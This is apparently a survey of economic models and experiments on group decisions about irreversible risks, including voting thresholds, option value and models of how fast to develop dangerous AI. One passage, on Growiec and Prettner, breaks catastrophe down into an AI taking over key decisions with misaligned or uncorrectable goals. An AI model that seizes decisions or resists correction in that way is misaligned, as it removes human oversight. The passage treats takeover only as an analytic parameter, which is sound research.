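Ben should wait, although he would deploy now if he could not do so later. The information is worth 0.855 − 0.355 = 0.5 to him, because it lets him avoid the catastrophe. Economists call this *quasi-option value*. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). According to OECD guidance, it requires uncertainty, a step that nobody can reverse and a chance to learn.

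With the test on its way, Ben should deploy at once only if he thinks the risk is below about 1%, compared with 9.1% when he had no reason to wait. The same calculation lowers the cut-off for Ana and Chen from 2.0% to 0.2%. Ana would still deploy now because her estimate is 0.1%, but Ben would join Chen in voting to wait, so the vote would be two to one for waiting.

Voters who disagree about the odds can agree to wait for a perfect test because its result would leave them nothing to argue about. In most cases, though, a voter who agrees to wait leaves the later decision to a group that may decide against them.

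### How a second vote changes the first

*The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) studies a group that can approve an irreversible project now, or wait and vote once more. In each of two periods, every voter has an even chance of being a winner or a loser from the project. A winner gets 1 − *c* in that period and a loser gets −*c*, where *c* is the project's cost per person. Voters know their first-period position, but they learn their second-period position only when that period begins. One of the paper's examples is a university department deciding whether to hire a professor whom some colleagues will come to like and others won't.

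Suppose the group is large and *c* is 0.2, so the project is a good one. A current loser who approves it now expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.3 in the second, a total of +0.1. Under simple majority, a second vote would have an even chance of approving the project, so waiting is worth half of 0.3, or 0.15, and the current loser votes no. Under a two-thirds rule, the second vote would almost certainly fail, since only about half of a large group will be winners. Waiting is then worth almost nothing, so the current loser votes yes, and the group approves a good project sooner than it would under simple majority.

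When *c* is 0.8, the project is a bad one, and even a current winner expects −0.1 from approving it. But under simple majority he expects −0.15 from waiting, because the second vote may impose the project after he has become a loser. He therefore votes for the project even though he expects to lose from it, which Messner and Polborn compare to "committing suicide out of a fear of death". Under a two-thirds rule he no longer has this fear, so he votes no.

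| In a very large group | Simple majority, with a possible second vote | Two-thirds rule, with a possible second vote | Simple majority, one vote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current losers vote yes if *c* is at most | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Current winners vote yes if *c* is at most | 5/6 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Average payoff if *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

If the group has to choose one rule for all projects, and *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (63.6%) and two thirds, rounded up to a whole number of voters. For five voters it is four. In a very large group, every threshold clearly above one half gives almost the same result. Simple majority does much worse, and even unanimity beats it in all but the smallest groups.

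The last column of the table shows that the option to wait can leave a society worse off. Under simple majority, a large group would do better if its first vote were final. Messner and Polborn prove that in any group of more than five, simple majority with no second vote beats even the best rule that allows a second vote. This could never happen to Ben on his own, because he can ignore an option he doesn't want, while a voter can't ignore a second ballot. Messner and Polborn suggest that this may be why universities often forbid departments to postpone a tenure decision, even when they would learn more about the candidate by waiting another year.

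These results depend on how people's fortunes change. If voters tend to win or lose together in the second period, the best threshold for a large group rises to about 80%. The average payoff is then 0.197, and the option to wait does some good. Under simple majority the average payoff is 0.172, and the option still does harm. If today's winners tend to remain winners, the best threshold falls. With 15 voters, it is ten votes when each person's chance of staying as they are is at most about 64%, nine when that chance is between about 64% and 92%, and eight, a simple majority, when it is higher. When nobody's position ever changes, voters learn nothing by waiting, and simple majority is best.

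### Brexit and the repeated referendum

On 23 June 2016 the United Kingdom voted by simple majority to leave the European Union. A vote to remain would have allowed another referendum later, but few people expected that the country could rejoin within a generation after leaving. Quebec in 1995 and Scotland in 2014 also used simple majorities for their independence referendums, while Montenegro required 55% in 2006. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a country that votes repeatedly until it leaves.

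In the model, remaining pays everyone ½ in each period. Leaving pays 1 to that period's winners and 0 to its losers. The share of winners varies at random with events such as a recession or a refugee crisis, both before and after the country leaves. Payoffs in the next period count *δ* times as much as payoffs now, where *δ* is below 1.

If leaving were reversible, a planner who wanted the highest average payoff would leave whenever winners were a majority. Since it isn't, the planner should leave only when the share of winners is above

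½ + the option value of remaining.

If every share of winners is equally likely, this cut-off is (1 − √(1 − *δ*))/*δ*, which is two thirds when *δ* is 0.75 and 76% when *δ* is 0.9.

Sometimes the planner should never leave. Suppose the average share of winners, *m*, is below one half. Leaving then costs the average voter ½ − *m* in each later period, which adds up to (½ − *m*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*). The most that leaving can bring in the current period is ½, when everybody happens to be a winner. The later losses are at least as large as this gain when

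*δ* ≥ 1/(2(1 − *m*)).

For *m* = 43%, never leaving is best if *δ* is at least 0.875.

Voters may choose to leave even when all of them would prefer to remain for ever. Take *m* = 43% and *δ* = 0.95, with winners in the majority about 40% of the time. Remaining for ever is worth 1.36 more in future payoffs than leaving now, and a current winner gains only 0.50 by leaving at once, so even the winners would prefer never to leave. But suppose each of them expects everybody else to vote according to how things stand that day. Under simple majority, the country will then leave the first time that winners outnumber losers, which has a 92% chance of happening within five votes. Remaining today only postpones the exit, so it is worth only 0.35 more in future payoffs than leaving now. Since this is less than 0.50, the winners vote to leave, as each expected the others to do.

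If the voters had expected one another to remain, they would have remained, so a simple majority rule can produce either outcome. In this example, requiring two-thirds prevents the bad outcome, leaving. Leaving would take longer under that rule, which raises the value of remaining today to just over 0.50, so the winners no longer want to leave. If *δ* were 0.9, the threshold would have to be about 79%.

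In Moldovanu and Rosar's model of an irreversible decision to leave, a voting threshold that is too high does less damage than one that is too low, even though it lets a minority block a change the majority wants, which is the usual objection to supermajority rules. If never leaving is best, the loss from simple majority can grow without limit as the future becomes more important. If leaving is usually better, the loss from too high a threshold stays below 1, the payoff a winner gets from one period outside. This loss is limited because people who would lose from leaving now but benefit later also start voting to leave when they expect a long wait for the change.

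Their remedy for the bad outcome is to require a clear margin for a final decision in either direction, and to vote again if neither side reaches it. Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit, described something similar before the referendum when he said that a 52–48 result would be "unfinished business" but a two-thirds vote to remain would end the matter. Under this rule, a vote held when most people would lose from leaving can settle the question for good. Remaining today therefore brings a real chance of remaining permanently, so even people who would gain from leaving now vote to remain if they give the future enough weight. Any margin would work in the example above, but its size matters if leaving is sometimes the right choice.

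The remedy works only if a country can commit to remaining. A group deciding on a dangerous technology may find it harder to commit to a ban, because a later majority can usually lift the ban but cannot reverse a catastrophe.

### Too little learning and too much delay

Voters in both of these models learn by waiting. In *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009), they learn only while they are trying out a reform, and they can go back to the status quo. For example, a community might let everyone choose their own work, and its members would gradually discover who has a talent for it. Someone who votes to continue faces two risks: the winners may become a majority and keep the reform for good, trapping the losers, or voters who are still unsure may end it for those who have found that it suits them.

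Suppose five people vote by simple majority on a reform that pays winners twice as much as the status quo and losers nothing. Two already know that they are winners, and the others would find out almost immediately. Anyone deciding alone would continue, since a quick trial costs next to nothing. But as soon as one of the three unsure voters turns out to be a winner, there is a majority for keeping the reform. Each of the three has a one-in-three chance of being that person. Otherwise they are stuck with the reform, whether or not it suits them. If *q* is the chance that the reform suits an unsure voter, continuing beats the status quo only when

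1/3 + (2/3)*q* > 1/2,

so they stop if *q* is below 25%. With 101 voters, 50 of them known winners, they stop if *q* is below 49%. That is almost the 50% cut-off of someone who puts no value on learning.

In Strulovici's basic model, majorities always experiment too little, and no fixed voting threshold is best in every case. A group can get the right amount of experimentation by agreeing in advance on a schedule that raises the threshold for continuing over time. When a trial can also bring bad news, groups may stop too early or too late. For a dangerous technology, the model fits small trials that everyone can survive, but not full deployment, after which the voters may have no status quo to return to.

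Groups that only have to watch the evidence come in may also stop too soon. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, describe a committee choosing between two final options as evidence accumulates in public. In a committee of three, for example, one member might lean towards deploying a technology and another towards a permanent ban, while the third mainly wants a quick decision. Under simple majority rule, the third member will vote with whichever side the evidence favours at the time. Each of the others therefore has a reason to settle the matter while the evidence favours their side, before a small swing gives the other side a majority. Deliberation can end almost immediately, even in a large group with only one very impatient member.

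Under a supermajority rule, one impatient member's vote is not enough to end deliberation. One extremely patient member can hold up the group for ever only if the rule is unanimity. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) finds that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Longer deliberation isn't always better for the members, though, because the delay itself makes them worse off. In the model in *Collective Sampling* (2023), a group learns too little if any member can end the inquiry, and possibly too much if ending it takes everybody's consent.

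Delay does the most harm when the open question is who will benefit. In the main example in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg 2024), two regions must both agree to pay for a railway, and a firm will then build a factory in one of them. Both may be willing to pay before the firm announces its choice, but afterwards the region without the factory will block the railway permanently. Ginzburg shows that the two sides often wait too long, and that a deadline is often best for them together, even though one side gains from the delay. Although more information helps a group avoid a shared danger, it can prevent agreement between rivals who would have agreed before learning which of them would win.

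### When the voters disagree about the risk

Most of these models don't match the problem facing Ana, Ben and Chen, because the voters in them differ in what they stand to gain or lose but agree about the probabilities. Ana and Chen have the same values, but Ana puts the risk at 0.1% and Chen puts it at 30%.

Chan and Suen show that if everybody interprets new evidence in the same way, a model can treat a difference in beliefs as a difference in preferences. Someone with Chen's 30% and an *L* of 50 votes exactly like someone with Ben's 5% and an *L* of about 407. Ana votes like someone with Ben's 5% and an *L* of 0.95. This is enough to predict how they will vote, now and after any test, but not to determine which rule is best for them. A planner who took the 407 literally would count Chen's belief, which may be mistaken, as a greater harm.

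*Belief Polarization and Investment* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2019) models two partners who must agree to invest in a project and must also agree before they can abandon it and recover a fixed sum. They see the same cash flow but disagree about how fast it will grow, and they don't learn from each other or from the results. The pessimist would invest if he could decide when to stop. But he expects the optimist to hold on for too long, so he votes against a project that each of them would accept if they could control the exit. Chen might likewise accept a small, reversible trial if he could halt it himself, but reject it if Ana and Ben would decide when to stop. *Group-Managed Real Options* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2022) finds that such disagreement also makes groups delay investments.

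With three voters, a rule that requires at least two thirds of the votes is the same as simple majority. Ana and Ben are enough, so the group deploys. In a large electorate with equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Chen, exactly two thirds would vote yes, and deployment would be blocked if one of them switched to no. Under a unanimity rule, Chen's vote blocks deployment whatever the others think.

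Whether waiting is useful depends on what evidence would change people's votes. A warning that is ten times as likely from an unsafe technology as from a safe one multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, and a clean result that is ten times as likely from a safe technology divides them by ten.

| Voter | Current vote | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | A warning at least 20 times as likely if the technology is unsafe |
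| Ben | Yes | A warning at least 1.9 times as likely if the technology is unsafe |
| Chen | No | A clean result at least 21.4 times as likely if the technology is safe |

Suppose a test that will be ready in a year detects 80% of unsafe technologies and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. A warning is eight times as likely for an unsafe technology as for a safe one, and a clean result is 4.5 times as likely for a safe technology as for an unsafe one. Under simple majority, the test is valuable because a warning would change Ben's vote and stop deployment. If the delay again reduces the benefits by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.67 to Ben, compared with 0.45 for deploying now. He and Chen therefore vote to wait, so the group can use the test without needing a supermajority rule.

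Under unanimity, the same test could not change the decision on its own. A warning would confirm the present decision, and a clean result would lower Chen's estimate from 30% to 8.7%, still far above his cut-off of 2.0%. Two independent clean tests would leave him just above it, at 2.1%, so it would take three to change his vote.

A weaker test might not change anyone's vote under either rule. If it detects half of the unsafe technologies and gives a false alarm for 30% of the safe ones, a warning is only 1.7 times as likely if the technology is unsafe as if it is safe, which isn't enough to change even Ben's vote. Chen may also believe that the danger will appear only after full deployment. A clean trial would then be just as likely whether or not the technology is safe, and he would be right to ignore any number of them. Time alone doesn't help either. Messner and Polborn's voters learn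 because their own circumstances change from one period to the next, but a risk that nobody investigates may be just as uncertain in ten years.

When no such evidence is coming, waiting has no option value, and a supermajority rule needs a different justification. One is that the voters' private judgments are themselves evidence, and the group should require a bigger majority before relying on them when the possible loss is large. Another is that people who bear a risk should be able to refuse it. A group that raises the threshold in order to learn more has to arrange tests that could change the deciding vote, which is Ben's under simple majority and Chen's under unanimity.

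## Economic models of how fast to develop dangerous AI

In most economic models of AI development, a single planner with one probability of catastrophe and one set of values decides how much AI to develop and when. These models can't be used to settle disagreements within a group, but varying the planner's beliefs and values separately shows how much the decision depends on each.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

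Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma* (journal version 2024), considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. The planner chooses how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. Jones sets it at 6 for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000. The planner should therefore start the AI only if the annual risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to further growth, so at some point the planner should stop.

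That point depends on *risk aversion*, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At 2, utility has an upper limit. If death is worth 0 and an average American life today is worth 6, a life with infinite consumption is worth only 7. If the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, a planner whose risk aversion is 1 would run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. A planner whose risk aversion is 2 would stop after 4.5 years, accepting a 4% chance for a 57% rise.

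Rich and poor people would disagree even if they had the same risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times their own yearly consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 times to someone who consumes twice the average. The first person would start the AI at any annual risk below 4%, and the second only at a risk below 0.8%.

In Jones's second model the planner faces the whole risk at once, and should launch the AI if

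(1 − risk) × worth of the future with AI > worth of the future without it.

Consumption grows by 2% a year without the AI and by 10% with it. The AI might also halve death rates, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cut-off in the three-person vote was 1/(1 + *L*), so each cut-off corresponds to a value of *L*.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Equivalent *L* | Highest acceptable risk if death rates also halve | Equivalent *L* |
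|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 1.9 | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 19 | 29% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 52 | 26.5% | 2.8 |

Even infinite consumption would raise the cut-off only from 4.9% to 7.1% at a risk aversion of 2. Longer lives would raise it much more because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer.

Ana and Chen, whose *L* is 50, resemble Jones's planner with a risk aversion of 3 who doesn't expect the technology to lengthen lives. If a medical forecast convinced Chen that it would double life expectancy, his *L* would drop to about 2.8 and his cut-off would rise to 26.5%, although his values would be unchanged. So *L* can also reflect beliefs about the benefits, and evidence could resolve some disagreements that look like conflicts of values.

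A planner who discounts the future less may accept more or less extinction risk from AI, depending on whether the AI also lowers death rates. For an AI that brings infinite consumption immediately, and a risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If death rates halve, it raises that cut-off from 30% to 91%. The more patient planner cares more about the future that extinction would destroy, but also more about the extra life that success would add.

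### How the value of being alive drives the result

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk into steps. An AI that can do all economically valuable work may arrive (with probability *p*₁) and take over the most important decisions (*p*₂). Its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p*₃), or they may be good at first but impossible to correct when they go wrong (*p*₄). The probability of catastrophe is then

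*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total risk is 19%. If the AI is certain to arrive, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are 30% and *p*₄ is 50%, the total risk is almost the same, at 20%. But the chance of a takeover that goes well is 6% in the first case and 10.5% in the second, and only the first case includes a chance that the AI never arrives. Two voters can therefore agree on the total risk and still expect very different benefits.

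Growiec and Prettner's planner compares 1.75% annual growth without an AI takeover to much faster growth after one. If growth after a takeover is 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and 0.001% at 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Because of discounting, the planner would even accept extinction that was certain if it came at least 42 years later at a risk aversion of 1, 196 years at 1.5 or 379 years at 2.

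These cut-offs fall far more steeply than Jones's as risk aversion rises, mainly because the models value being alive differently. Jones values a year of life at six times yearly consumption at every level of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner instead give life zero utility at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results are consistent with present consumption being about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 11 times yearly consumption when risk aversion is 1, about 430 times when it is 1.5, and about 47,000 times when it is 2. At 1.5, someone who consumes $40,000 a year would value a year of life at about $17 million. If their model used Jones's multiple of six and nothing else changed, the cut-off at 1.5 would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

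Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. The case for refusing to build the AI at all depends heavily on the 0.28% figure, but the case for investing more in safety does not, because a planner who would accept a 16% risk would still pay to reduce it.

### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist and starts by simply adding up their years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. If a superintelligent AI ended ageing, that could rise to about 1,400, so launching it immediately would lengthen the average life if

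(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

The planner can also wait while safety research lowers the risk, although people go on dying in the meantime. In the simplest version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*),

where *m*₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and the planner should launch at a risk of 18.6%. Someone who puts today's risk at 5% would launch immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 8 months if today's risk is 20%, 9.4 years if it is 50% and 15.9 years if it is 99%. Optimists and pessimists who accept this model can therefore agree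 on how safe the AI must be at launch, while disagreeing by more than a decade about the date.

People with different life expectancies would also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. By the same formula, someone with ten years left would launch once the risk fell to 48%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it fell to 13%. If today's risk is 50%, the first would wait about four months and the second almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch.

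His more detailed versions add a second phase, between building the AI and deploying it. Researchers can then study the real system, so he expects safety to improve quickly at first. In many cases, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If the group can test the system, it should choose a policy that responds to the results, because waiting then also has option value.

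These results depend strongly on what Bostrom counts. He leaves out future generations and says a complete judgement would have to consider other factors too. His version with risk aversion uses a coefficient of 0.26, which applies to years of healthy life and is much milder than the values of 2 or 3 that Jones applies to consumption. Discounting also matters. If today's risk is 50% and research makes no progress, a planner who doesn't discount should launch at once, but one who discounts at 3% a year should never launch.

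### Learning by waiting and learning by scaling up

In those models the planner knows the risk or learns about it from tests, but a group may have to learn about the danger as the technology spreads. Jones cites a finding by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that delaying a transformative technology can be best when some of its harms are irreversible. In their model, society learns about the harms as time passes. Joshua Gans (2025) studies the opposite case, in which society learns by using the technology.

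*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that will turn out to be good or bad for society, and it can never scale down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more eager to proceed than society would want because it suffers less of the harm or captures more of the gain.

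The proposed solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. That path becomes the firm's maximum for each period, and she revises it as evidence arrives.

In a one-period example, suppose safe deployment is worth 1 to both the firm and society, while a catastrophe causes a loss of 10 for society but only 2 for the firm. The regulator puts the risk at 5% and allows deployment, which has an expected value to society of 0.45. The firm then runs a private test. If a bad result raises its estimate of the risk to 40%, deployment is worth −0.2 to the firm, so it holds back, and society avoids an expected loss of 3.4. If the result raises the estimate only to 20%, the firm deploys, although deployment is now worth −1.2 to society. Averaged over the possible test results, however,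 the value to society cannot fall below the 0.45 it would get if the firm learned nothing and deployed as planned. Any result that makes deployment a loss for the firm makes it a larger loss for society, so the firm's restraint can only help.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no system of taxes or caps has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however much keener it is than the regulator to develop the technology. If there are finitely many levels of technology, the speed limit is also the only rule with the best worst case that a regulator would never have reason to replace midway.

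The guarantee applies to society's average payoff, so a firm can still cause a catastrophe while obeying the limit. The model also assumes that everyone starts with the same probability, but Ana and Chen disagree about the odds and would want very different limits. An adaptive speed limit is therefore a good way to control a firm, but only after a group has chosen its odds.

### Promising both safety and speed

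Recent proposals for pacing AI are meant to limit both the danger and the delay, since a long delay could let a rival take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no advance in capability will come more than a year late.

A company divides its growing computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The monthly hazard is

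(danger of operating the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−safety knowledge).

Nobody knows how much knowledge a month of safety research produces. In Gan's main scenario, operating the final model without any protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the scenario's central estimate of productivity, one halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline is 12 months later, which leaves 30 months. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the central estimate, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

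That is a minimum, since the company must also build the stronger models. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough. The company first spends a year only on safety, then follows its original development path a year late. By then computing power has quadrupled, so that path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and nearly all the rest can go to safety.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out (central estimate = 1) | What the regulator can promise | Five-year value of services lost |
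|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | Not both | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Both | 13% |
| 1 | Both, with a cheaper policy | 4.1% |

If productivity is 0.69, the 13% policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. If productivity equals the central estimate, the policy leaves a 2% chance, compared with 75% for full-speed development. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months.

The AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, supplied the 75%, the 18 months, the year of tolerable delay and a guess that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40%. Gan derives the central estimate of productivity from that last guess by treating the rules as a 12-month pause. He describes the numbers as judgments rather than estimates, but the need for a lower bound on productivity doesn't depend on them.

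Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35 for someone who puts the full-speed risk at 25%, and to about 0.1 for someone who puts it at 5%. Optimists and pessimists would therefore disagree about whether the regulator can keep the same two promises.

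A monthly ceiling on risk also does little by itself to limit the total. At the scenario's ceiling of about 4.9% a month, the total risk over 30 months could reach 77%. The policy's total risk is much lower only because the monthly risk stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. Slowing down without learning can even be harmful. If safety research achieved nothing, rules that reserved fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the company would spend more time operating dangerous models.

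### Whether beliefs or values matter more

Jones's first model makes it possible to vary beliefs and values separately. The table shows how long the planner should run the AI.

| Annual risk of extinction | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (optimist) | 140 years | 11 years |
| 1% | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| 2% (pessimist) | Never start | Never start |

In the disagreement between the optimist and the pessimist, beliefs matter more than risk aversion because they determine whether to start at all. No change in risk aversion would persuade the pessimist to start, since the limit of 1.7% a year is the same for both columns. Once everyone's estimate is below that limit, risk aversion matters more. Raising the annual risk from 0.5% to 1% shortens the run by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5, while raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 shortens it by a factor of 9 to 13.

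Averaging the two estimates gives an annual risk of 1.25%. The planner would run the AI for 20 years if risk aversion is 1 and for 2.5 years if it is 2. The optimist would think this far too short, and the pessimist would think the group should never have started.

In Jones's second model, with faster growth as the only benefit, Ana, Ben and Chen would all launch if their risk aversion were about 1, because the cut-off would be 35% and even Chen's estimate is only 30%. If their risk aversion were 2, the cut-off would fall to 4.9%. Ana would still launch, but Ben, at 5%, and Chen would not, so the group would vote two to one against. A change in values can therefore reverse the vote even when everyone's odds stay the same.

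The choice of model can matter more than either disagreement. Bostrom's simplest case implies an *L* of 0.03, while Growiec and Prettner's case with a risk aversion of 1.5 implies an *L* of about 356, roughly 12,000 times as high. By comparison, Ana's and Chen's beliefs about the risk differ by a factor of 300.

Calibrating a model means choosing its inputs to match evidence, but much of the evidence these models need is missing or comes from other kinds of choices. Jones calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". The amounts people pay to avoid small risks of death help estimate the value of a year of life, but they don't show whether a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones's planner treats the two as equally bad, though Jones notes that many people don't. Growiec and Prettner warn that people's willingness to smooth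 their spending over time may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity should accept.

Data can't settle whose risk aversion to use. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to be made by a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who they think may be much more willing to gamble than the average person. A cut-off based on the average person's values would not stop them unless somebody could enforce it.

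## Laboratory experiments on group decisions under risk

An experimenter can set the odds and payoffs that a model assumes and then see whether people behave as the model predicts. Some early experiments tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theorem, which predicts that voters under a unanimity rule sometimes vote against their own evidence.

### Juries with jars instead of defendants

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey replaced the defendant with one of two jars of coloured balls, one representing guilt and the other innocence. Each subject privately drew one ball, whose colour indicated the correct jar 70% of the time, and groups of three or six then voted. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to deploying an unsafe technology.

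When conviction requires a unanimous vote, the theory predicts that 31% of subjects in groups of three and 65% in groups of six will vote to convict even though their ball pointed to innocence. The observed figures were 36% and 48%. Subjects therefore did vote strategically, and more of them did so in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than the theory predicts.

That shortfall makes a large difference because all six members must vote to convict. If everyone whose ball points to guilt votes to convict, a group of six would convict an innocent defendant about 19% of the time at the predicted 65%, but about 7% of the time at 48%. The experimenters found that groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theorem had suggested. They could explain both the individual votes and the group outcomes by assuming that people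 sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one careless vote to acquit blocks a conviction, while a careless vote to convict has no effect unless everyone else votes the same way. However, at 48%, the same group would also acquit a guilty defendant about 64% of the time.

These subjects knew how reliable a ball was, but people voting on a new technology seldom know how reliable their evidence is. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) gave their subjects no probabilities and still found strategic voting.

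Real committees also talk before they vote. Goeree and Yariv (2011) ran a similar experiment with groups of nine under simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules, and let some groups exchange messages first. Some groups had a common goal, while others had conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules led to different outcomes. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule, mainly because subjects told one another what they had seen.

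Discussion works well here because the subjects agree on how strongly each ball favors a jar. If each ball indicates the correct jar 70% of the time, anyone who counts five balls for one jar and four for the other should calculate a 70% chance of the first jar. Ana and Chen might share all their test results and still disagree about what the results mean, and Goeree and Yariv's experiment doesn't show that discussion would resolve that kind of dispute.

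Group discussion can pool only the evidence that members have collected. In *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions*, Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues let committee members pay for a private clue before voting. Members bought clues more often under majority rule than under unanimity, and many voted without one. In theory, a clue is worth less under unanimity because someone else's no vote can make it useless. A group that requires unanimous consent may therefore need to pay for its tests collectively.

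### Whether groups stop looking too soon

Chan and Suen's model predicts that a majority may settle a question too early when its members differ in patience. They later joined an experiment that left out those differences, *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022). The 254 participants, recruited at Princeton, decided either alone or in groups of three. A computer picked answer A or B with equal probability, and a screen showed the probability that the answer was A, updated as evidence came in. A correct guess paid $2, and each minute of watching cost 40 cents. Everyone in a group saw the same evidence and received the same payoff.

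The best policy is to stop once one answer reaches a probability of 81%, however long that takes. This is true for individuals and for groups under either voting rule, so in theory the rule shouldn't matter.

| Who decided | Average probability of being right when they stopped | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 81% | 39 seconds |
| One person | 77% | 34 seconds |
| Two votes out of three | 73% | 23 seconds |
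| All three | 82% | 47 seconds |

Majorities stopped in half the time that unanimous groups took, and could expect to be wrong 27% of the time instead of 18%.

Requiring unanimity didn't make individuals more careful. When the researchers put people who had played alone into imaginary groups of three and used the slowest person's decision, the results almost exactly matched those of the real unanimous groups. But the real majority groups were hastier than imaginary groups that used the middle person's decision, so something about majority rule made people rush.

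Reshidi and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people may want a say in the outcome, and under majority rule two members can end the round before the third has voted. Second, participants accepted less certainty the longer they had waited. In the second half of the majority sessions, the probability at which groups stopped fell by almost one percentage point with each extra five seconds. A patient member who expects the other two to soon settle for weak evidence has less to gain by holding out.

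After subtracting the cost of waiting, unanimous groups achieved 89% of the possible improvement over guessing immediately, compared with 82% for majorities. The difference is only about two cents a round because the unanimous groups took longer to reach their more accurate decisions. Accuracy would matter much more if a wrong answer were catastrophic. *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, also reports that groups decided faster but less accurately under majority rule and achieved the best results under unanimity.

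In other sessions, groups had to set the length of the search in advance, and they set it too long. Groups deciding by majority chose 36 seconds on average and groups that had to be unanimous chose 40, when the best choice was 30. They ended up worse off overall than groups that could stop at any time, but under majority rule they were slightly more accurate (74% against 73%). A fixed testing period might therefore protect the public from a hasty committee, especially if most of the harm from waiting falls on the committee and most of the harm from a mistake falls on the public.

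In this experiment, both answers needed the same number of votes, and the group kept watching until one of them had enough. A group voting on a dangerous technology usually needs votes only to go ahead, so requiring unanimity may not lengthen its search in the same way.

### An extra vote in the middle of a trial

In Strulovici's model, voters instead abandon a promising reform too early because they fear that those who gain from it will become a majority and impose it on everyone. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested a small version of the model with 96 students at George Mason University.

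Each member of a three-person group had an even chance of getting 500 or 50 tokens from a risky project. The safe alternative paid everyone 350 tokens, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar. If the group started the project, two rounds of news followed, and in each round a future winner had a 50% chance of learning that they would win. Under the first voting rule, the group voted after the first round on whether to continue and after the second on whether to adopt the project permanently.

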